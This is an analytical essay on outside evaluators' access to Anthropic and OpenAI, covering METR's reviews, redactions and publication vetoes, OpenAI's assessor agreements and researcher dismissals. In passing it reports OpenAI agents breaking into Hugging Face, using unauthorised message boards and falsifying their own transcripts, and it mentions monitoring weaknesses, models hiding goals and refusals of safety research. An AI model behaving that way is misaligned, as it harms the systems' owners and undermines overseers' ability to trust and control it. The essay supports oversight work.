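METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also describes the redactions more exactly. Anthropic cut five passages from the public report and marked each with a footnote. It attributed four cuts to intellectual property and the fifth to public safety. METR wrote that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. For the fifth, METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been a better label. METR found all five cuts defensible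 but thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little downside.

METR also received information that appeared in no version of the report. It asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and dropped several objections after reading the answers. For example, METR asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic's explanation satisfied METR, but readers learn only that an explanation exists. METR did disclose that an automated check of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that one of Anthropic's tests of covert misbehaviour had methodological problems. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included any of this correspondence in the report, so METR's favourable view of the redactions applies only to the five marked passages.

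METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic also held a general veto over publication, which METR said was there because the process was still a pilot and hoped to remove later. But Anthropic let METR tell people throughout that the review was under way, which made the veto less useful.

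### A conclusion without adequate support

METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is much less favourable. It examines Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company.

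METR saw the survey questions, which were not public. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Employees could also read on the form that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and the most important table was about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

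Five employees initially gave answers implying a higher risk. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR published this along with the more accurate result that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. Someone with only Anthropic's published summary could not have found the error.

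METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and months of public use suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the fields that mattered. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Readers can check much of this reasoning, since METR's test results are public and anyone can look for credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a scientific field and find none.

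Anthropic still had a veto but cut nothing from the review. METR again published two versions and, in its summary of the reviews, recommended the one that treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue. Anthropic's own section contained no marked redactions for METR to judge. The section relied heavily on unpublished evaluations, internal monitoring and the survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published them. A document with no marked redactions can therefore still leave out most of the evidence, for example by summarising a survey without showing the questions.

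### The dispute over control of publication

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models. As part of this plan, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar pledge days later.

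In private, the companies at first offered less generous terms. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One of those people said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8. The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time.

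Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until it had established a working relationship with them. The unnamed sources' account is plausible, since Anthropic had held a veto over METR's reviews as recently as May. The reported change came before Reuters published its story, so public criticism of the negotiations is unlikely to have caused it.

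### The terms of October 15

Anthropic announced the new arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), shortly after signing a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

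METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, which Reuters described as follows.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

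SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished. Anthropic can also block the review, so SecureBio has more than one reason to avoid a quarrel. A favourable report from SecureBio would therefore be weaker evidence than the same report from METR. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

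Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among these categories. Anthropic already withholds all three from METR's staff, so the right to redact them would matter mainly if METR came across such information by accident or if Anthropic chose to share it. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share details of architecture, after an internal review, when an assessment needs them. It withholds them by default because METR's staff may also work with other companies.

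Under the new terms, Anthropic can still insist on a redaction in METR's report, but if METR thinks it is unjustified, METR can say so publicly without revealing the information. Readers will then know that someone who has seen the material disagrees. In the 2025 review, Anthropic had invited METR's opinion on redactions to Anthropic's own report.

The six employees also work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the information available to the six.

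### Eleven weeks of internal data

One of those other projects produced METR's most important finding about Anthropic so far. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. Although the assessment came out soon after the October announcement, it was separate from the embedded team's work and was done on older terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the process had begun earlier in the year. Its terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information.

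Anthropic gave METR measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also saw forecasts for future models and Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up, and it interviewed the employees responsible.

METR's main estimate was that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range reflects the researchers' judgement of everything they saw, including what they could not publish. The team disagreed, and the estimate represents the view of most of those who worked on the project.

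A narrower measurement supports the estimate. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would make roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The interval covers only uncertainty in the measured trend, not the possibility that the index exaggerates progress because it measures tasks with easily checked answers, or that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

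METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the rate has doubled and the causes simply add up, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Employees gave much larger figures in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

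METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that were still internal. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have concluded that ability had jumped once and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The internal models' scores rule out that interpretation.

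### What Anthropic removed

METR opened its assessment with a redaction statement, which appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say whether Anthropic had removed material those conclusions depended on. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

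METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It wrote that the table and other remarks in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but that some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been redacted. Zvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of various possible bottlenecks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the cuts limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic had withheld information about exactly what was driving it.

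| Question | What METR could publish | What readers lack |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | About twice as fast, possibly 1.3 or 3 times; benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast | More detailed estimates |
| What is causing it? | Probably, for the most part, Anthropic's use of AI | Exactly what is driving the speed-up |
| Will something soon stop it? | METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months | The analysis of various bottlenecks |

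The missing analysis of bottlenecks is a serious loss. METR said its understanding of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. An outside expert on chips or training data might have spotted a limit METR overlooked, or confirmed that there was none.

McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good argument for hiding methods, because a competitor that learned which technique had produced a large gain could copy it within weeks or months. The argument is weaker for figures that show only how fast something is growing, since METR had already told competitors that a large speed-up was possible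 and that nothing seemed likely to stop it soon.

The argument is also hard for outsiders to test, because a company would make much the same cuts whether it cared only about safety or only about its lead over competitors. METR could have helped readers by saying which cuts it considered necessary, as it did in its 2025 and March 2026 reviews. The October terms give the embedded team a right to do this.

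### Evidence or a trusted verdict

A redaction right works well when the evaluator's conclusion is still useful without the secret facts. In November, METR's conclusion was only partly useful without them. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. It conceded that its report was not transparent about the evidence, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than ideal.

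Suppose an evaluator sees secret evidence and then announces that a claim is 80% likely to be true. If the evaluator's initial estimate was 20%, the evidence multiplied the odds by 16. If it was 60%, the evidence multiplied them by less than 3. A reader who began at 10%, and who trusts the evaluator to have weighed the evidence correctly, should end at 64% in the first case and 23% in the second. The reader can't tell which case applies from the verdict alone, and so also needs to know either the evidence or the evaluator's initial estimate.

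METR did give some idea of its initial expectations, writing that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power. Zvi says that METR's team had not expected one. This suggests that the hidden evidence was fairly strong, but readers cannot tell how strong, or whether another expert would have interpreted it the same way.

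Public evidence also lets people hold a company to its own rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's published safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Other readers can make the same comparison whether or not they trust METR's view of the risk. Five days after the report appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders would need more detail about the present speed-up and its causes to decide whether current models had already met the threshold, and that detail is largely what Anthropic removed.

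Publishing more would have a downside if McCandlish is right about the roadmap. But the case for withholding evidence is strongest for technical methods, and Cotra's comparison depends mostly on rates and causes. Anthropic could probably have described more of these in general terms without teaching competitors much.

### Is METR independent enough?

The more the public has to rely on METR's judgement, the more METR's independence matters. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no, objecting that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic's staff and dependent on access that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges wrote four days after Amodei's essay and a month before Anthropic announced its terms.

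METR's size limits how much it can review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he expects the six embedded employees to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it can probably afford to hire, but Anthropic decides how many people to admit. Any problems the six find are still real, but if they report none in some part of the company, readers need to know whether anyone looked there.

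Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. METR also falls a little short of Anthropic's standard, which rules out financial or operational dependence on the company under evaluation, because it uses the model access and tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

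METR's record does not show whether these ties affect its judgement. In its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning and then accepted the main conclusion. A reviewer reluctant to offend might do the same, but so would a fair one if the models posed little risk, and METR's exposure of the miscounted survey answer did not favour Anthropic. METR's alarming conclusion in the November assessment is limited evidence of independence, because McCandlish agreed with much of it and a company preparing to sell shares to the public may not mind investors hearing that its products are improving twice as fast. METR has yet to publish a finding from inside Anthropic that would clearly stop a product launch or cost the company a lot of money.

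The objection about access still applies under the October terms. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike bank examiners, METR has no legal power to stay if Anthropic ends the arrangement. But Anthropic has announced the arrangement and METR has promised to describe the limits on its access, so a withdrawal would be much more noticeable than a silent exit from METR's four-company exercise. Anthropic could still make the work harder in ways outsiders would not notice, such as by answering questions slowly, and readers would depend on METR to report it.

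Someone who distrusts METR can still learn a lot from the May review, because METR described the survey questions and the missing answer, and anyone can judge whether they undermine Anthropic's argument. In the November assessment, that reader can independently check the benchmark trend and little else.

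## OpenAI's on-site assessors: one pledge and several sets of terms

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and it now lets evaluators into its offices. The terms for these evaluators vary, whereas Anthropic gave METR's embedded team a single set. METR worked at OpenAI under two quite different arrangements in the summer of 2026, and in November OpenAI announced four more agreements, each with its own scope.

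Both summer exercises also involved Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control when their intentions are uncertain. The Hugging Face investigation examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into that company's systems in July. The monitoring review tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its agents. The two overlapped in time, but the monitoring review was far less open than the investigation.

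### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

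The agreement excluded everything else, so the investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had reached, or whether the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. They also could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI also chose the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The investigators give the official start as June 26, but almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents later misused, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These limits are sensible for a study of the attack, but OpenAI had said at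 a security conference that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13. The report therefore covers one week in detail but gives little evidence of how unusual that week was.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked OpenAI for data, which it supplied. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the files.

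OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' main message board. Fifteen of these concerned the attack, but the investigators could find the writers of only three in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

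OpenAI then invited the team back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team had already seen. It had selected them with a simple search that the team could inspect. In another sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and nearly all the rest to an agent in the set. The team learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the single two-day visit originally planned would have missed this.

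The investigators do not mention any right to return or to demand more data, but they were free to say what was missing. On August 3 they offered to continue with the existing data as long as they could describe its limits clearly, and OpenAI accepted. Their next draft warned that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI responded by collecting more data. Such a warning would have been awkward for the company if published, so the freedom to give one probably helped the team obtain better evidence.

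OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could broadly describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each cut. According to the redaction statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important that they could not agree how to describe.

The marked cuts are still substantial. The private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty, and some of the others appear as paraphrases in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Paraphrases make it harder for outsiders to dispute an interpretation, which matters because the investigators were unsure what some passages meant. They had also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warned that these agents had made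 mistakes.

OpenAI commented on several drafts of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* between August 2 and August 24. In response, the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report was also posted, argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could cut what it disliked and refuse access next time.

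The report does not read like one that OpenAI controlled, although the comment is right about the company's leverage. It says that about 1,200 agents joined an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The changes to emphasis and tone are harder to detect. A redaction statement covers only missing information, so a reader can't tell from it whether an earlier draft made the same facts sound worse.

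OpenAI published its own account on the same day, August 26. Fortune puts it at 37 pages and the investigators' report at 91. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims, so their work supports OpenAI's version only where the two cover the same events. On September 9, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to say by September 24 whether it had restricted any information for the investigation.

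### The monitoring review

The monitoring review ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, although OpenAI was expanding it during the review.

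This access was deeper in one respect than that of the Hugging Face investigators, who could not reach OpenAI's infrastructure directly. But the public got much less from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on October 22, more than ten weeks after the review ended. The Hugging Face report came out ten days after the team's last visit.

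OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had redacted. The review therefore lacked the safeguard in the worked example at the start, a required notice that material is missing. The summary may omit nothing important, but the absence of a notice doesn't show that.

A detailed description of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it, which is a good reason to keep much of the full report private. METR and Redwood said they had not designed the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which cites CNBC. By October, OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

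Security is a weaker reason to hide the existence of redactions. A sentence saying that OpenAI had removed material important to the conclusions would give an attacker almost no useful information. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Altman's pledge and the four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Details of the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the field, and Anthropic had made a similar promise to admit outside evaluators.

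On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce builds methods for examining AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the firms' access covers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

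The table compares the terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models' internal workings during training |
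| Duration | Four months | One phase; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope | Six weeks; about eight more intended for early 2027 | Not specified |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
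| Choice of interviewees | OpenAI chooses; Apollo may suggest people | Not specified | OpenAI approves them | Not specified |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings from the assessment | Findings, except results about internal-only models | Findings as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

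METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. It had proposed a much broader survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Choosing the largest run leaves OpenAI less room to pick one that it expects to look good, because size is an objective criterion, but a clean result would apply only to that run.

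The limit on what Transluce can publish matters more than its short stay. Its researchers will see unreleased models but cannot publish what they find about models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release. If Transluce found a serious problem in such a model that OpenAI's tests had missed, OpenAI would learn of it without the public finding out.

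Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than outside scrutiny. Goodfire will use its tools to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour, mostly to help OpenAI's staff. That could make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging OpenAI. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's past interest in buying it makes Goodfire less of an outsider.

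Apollo published the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

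That promise is useful but hard to enforce. Almost any detailed evidence of a flaw in training also reveals something about how OpenAI trains its models, so the company can usually cite intellectual property in good faith. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and readers will have to rely on those explanations to judge whether OpenAI is keeping to the spirit of the agreement.

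### What an assessor may do with an employee's remark

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that part of the monitoring system was switched off for a week in the spring, and Apollo asks for the logs. If the logs show the gap, Apollo has its own evidence and can report it, subject to redaction. If OpenAI cannot or will not provide the logs, Apollo can ask the company to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo's report may say that OpenAI declined to attest, and so Apollo cannot conclude that monitoring ran without interruption. Apollo is not allowed to report that an engineer described a week-long gap.

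The purpose of such a rule is sensible, since the engineer may have misremembered or been talking about a test system, and a published rumour could do unfair damage. But the official answer can also be wrong. Anthropic had to correct an assurance about training pressure after METR asked for details. Under Apollo's terms, a report could therefore end up including a company's mistaken attestation and omitting an employee's accurate remark.

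The right to report a refusal means an omission can't be completely hidden, but readers will find a refusal hard to interpret. OpenAI might refuse because the engineer was wrong, because nobody had time to check, or because the engineer was right and the fact was embarrassing. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, since readers would interpret one refusal in thirty requests very differently from twenty.

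The Hugging Face report contains a remark that the rule might have excluded. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to improvise unauthorised message boards since at least May, and the investigators published this although the earlier activity was outside their scope. Under Apollo's terms, the remark would have needed an attestation or independent proof. OpenAI would have had little reason to refuse, because it had already said something similar in public, but it could have blocked a remark that revealed something new.

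Apollo also has limited control over whom it hears from. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. An employee with a complaint about management still could not discuss it with the assessors in depth until management knew about the conversation.

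### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees had a recent reason to be careful. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

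Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

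The three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on October 8. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had fired anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

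Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports do not specify what information the researchers allegedly shared or which organisation received it. The Wall Street Journal did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak's account suggests a connection with METR, but he has no written record of the conversation it rests on. OpenAI did not describe the further breach of trust, so outsiders can't judge whether it justified dismissal or whether the company used a real breach as a pretext for removing critics.

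Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR, though its scope was narrower than METR wanted.

The dismissals could weaken the new assessments even if OpenAI acted fairly. Its remaining employees know that the company dismissed three colleagues over the handling of information, and that one of them says the problem was how he talked to an evaluator. They do not know exactly what he supposedly did wrong, so a cautious employee will stick to safe subjects. Apollo's attestation rule may make employees more cautious, because a request to confirm a remark reveals to OpenAI that somebody made it, and the list of approved interviewees is short enough that the company may be able to guess who. OpenAI could reduce the worry by publishing what employees may tell assessors and promising not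 to punish honest mistakes in those conversations.

### Whether the agreements keep the pledge

Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. He argued that assessors with an employee's access would differ from assessors hired for a specific job. Balesni recalled that during his last week at the company, he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and he wrote that nobody had a good answer. According to Mowshowitz, all three dismissed researchers think the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

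They have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but their main point depends on the terms themselves, which people without that grievance read in much the same way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots. An ordinary employee can ask a colleague about something odd in the code, or search old messages to see whether anyone worried about it. An assessor who must name the data and the people in advance will have trouble finding a problem that nobody has told them about.

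Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the main thing an embedded evaluator should check. Apollo's work comes closest because it will test claims about OpenAI's safeguards, but those claims concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice. An assessor could confirm all of these claims and still not know whether managers had skipped a required review before a launch.

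Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Different terms can be reasonable, because a team studying a model's internal workings needs different data from a team checking the company's tests. But they also make it risky to treat the four assessments as a joint verdict. All four reports could be reassuring even if there were serious problems in areas that none of the assessors covered.

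The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step towards broader ones. Mowshowitz was also glad that OpenAI had chosen credible organisations without being forced to.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It says it developed the protocols with the assessors' input to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurances, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

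This explains why OpenAI might begin with short projects and limited access. A narrow project lets both sides find out what goes wrong before outsiders get free access to the company's systems. But Altman did not describe the pledge as a distant goal, and Anthropic had already given METR's embedded team much broader access despite the lack of an industry standard. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has provided substantial access for particular studies, which is less than Altman promised.

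Two further projects will show whether the "first phase" label is accurate. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week assessment with a longer one in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. METR's second assessment is meant to examine OpenAI's monitoring more broadly than the first, but the two have not yet agreed on its scope. If it goes ahead, its publication terms will show whether METR can now tell readers what OpenAI removed.

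## Government testing in the United States and Britain: when the evaluator is also the policymaker

METR and Apollo can criticise a model, but a government can also keep it off the market. The US Department of Commerce runs both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before release, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. In June 2026 the bureau used those controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A company that discusses test access with the department is therefore talking to officials who may later restrict its product.

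Suppose a developer meets these officials to settle how long they may keep a model before launch. The meeting concerns the terms of an evaluation, but it is also a lobbying contact, because the company wants a short review and lenient rules. The officials depend on companies to offer access, since no general US law entitles them to see an unreleased model. Each side therefore has reasons to please the other, and outsiders can judge the agreement only if they see its terms or the test results.

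### What the American testers published, and why they stopped

American government testing grew out of voluntary promises. In 2023 seven companies told the White House that independent experts would do some of their security testing, O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. A year later CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Before the end of 2024 it and its British counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The reports identified the models, described the tests and gave the results.

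In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI didn't need any company's permission to test them. It concluded that they lagged behind American models. That may well have been true, but it also suited the policy of CAISI's parent agency, the Commerce Department, which was promoting American AI abroad. Readers have reason to check a tester's methods more closely when the result helps the tester's employer, and they could do so here because CAISI had described its methods.

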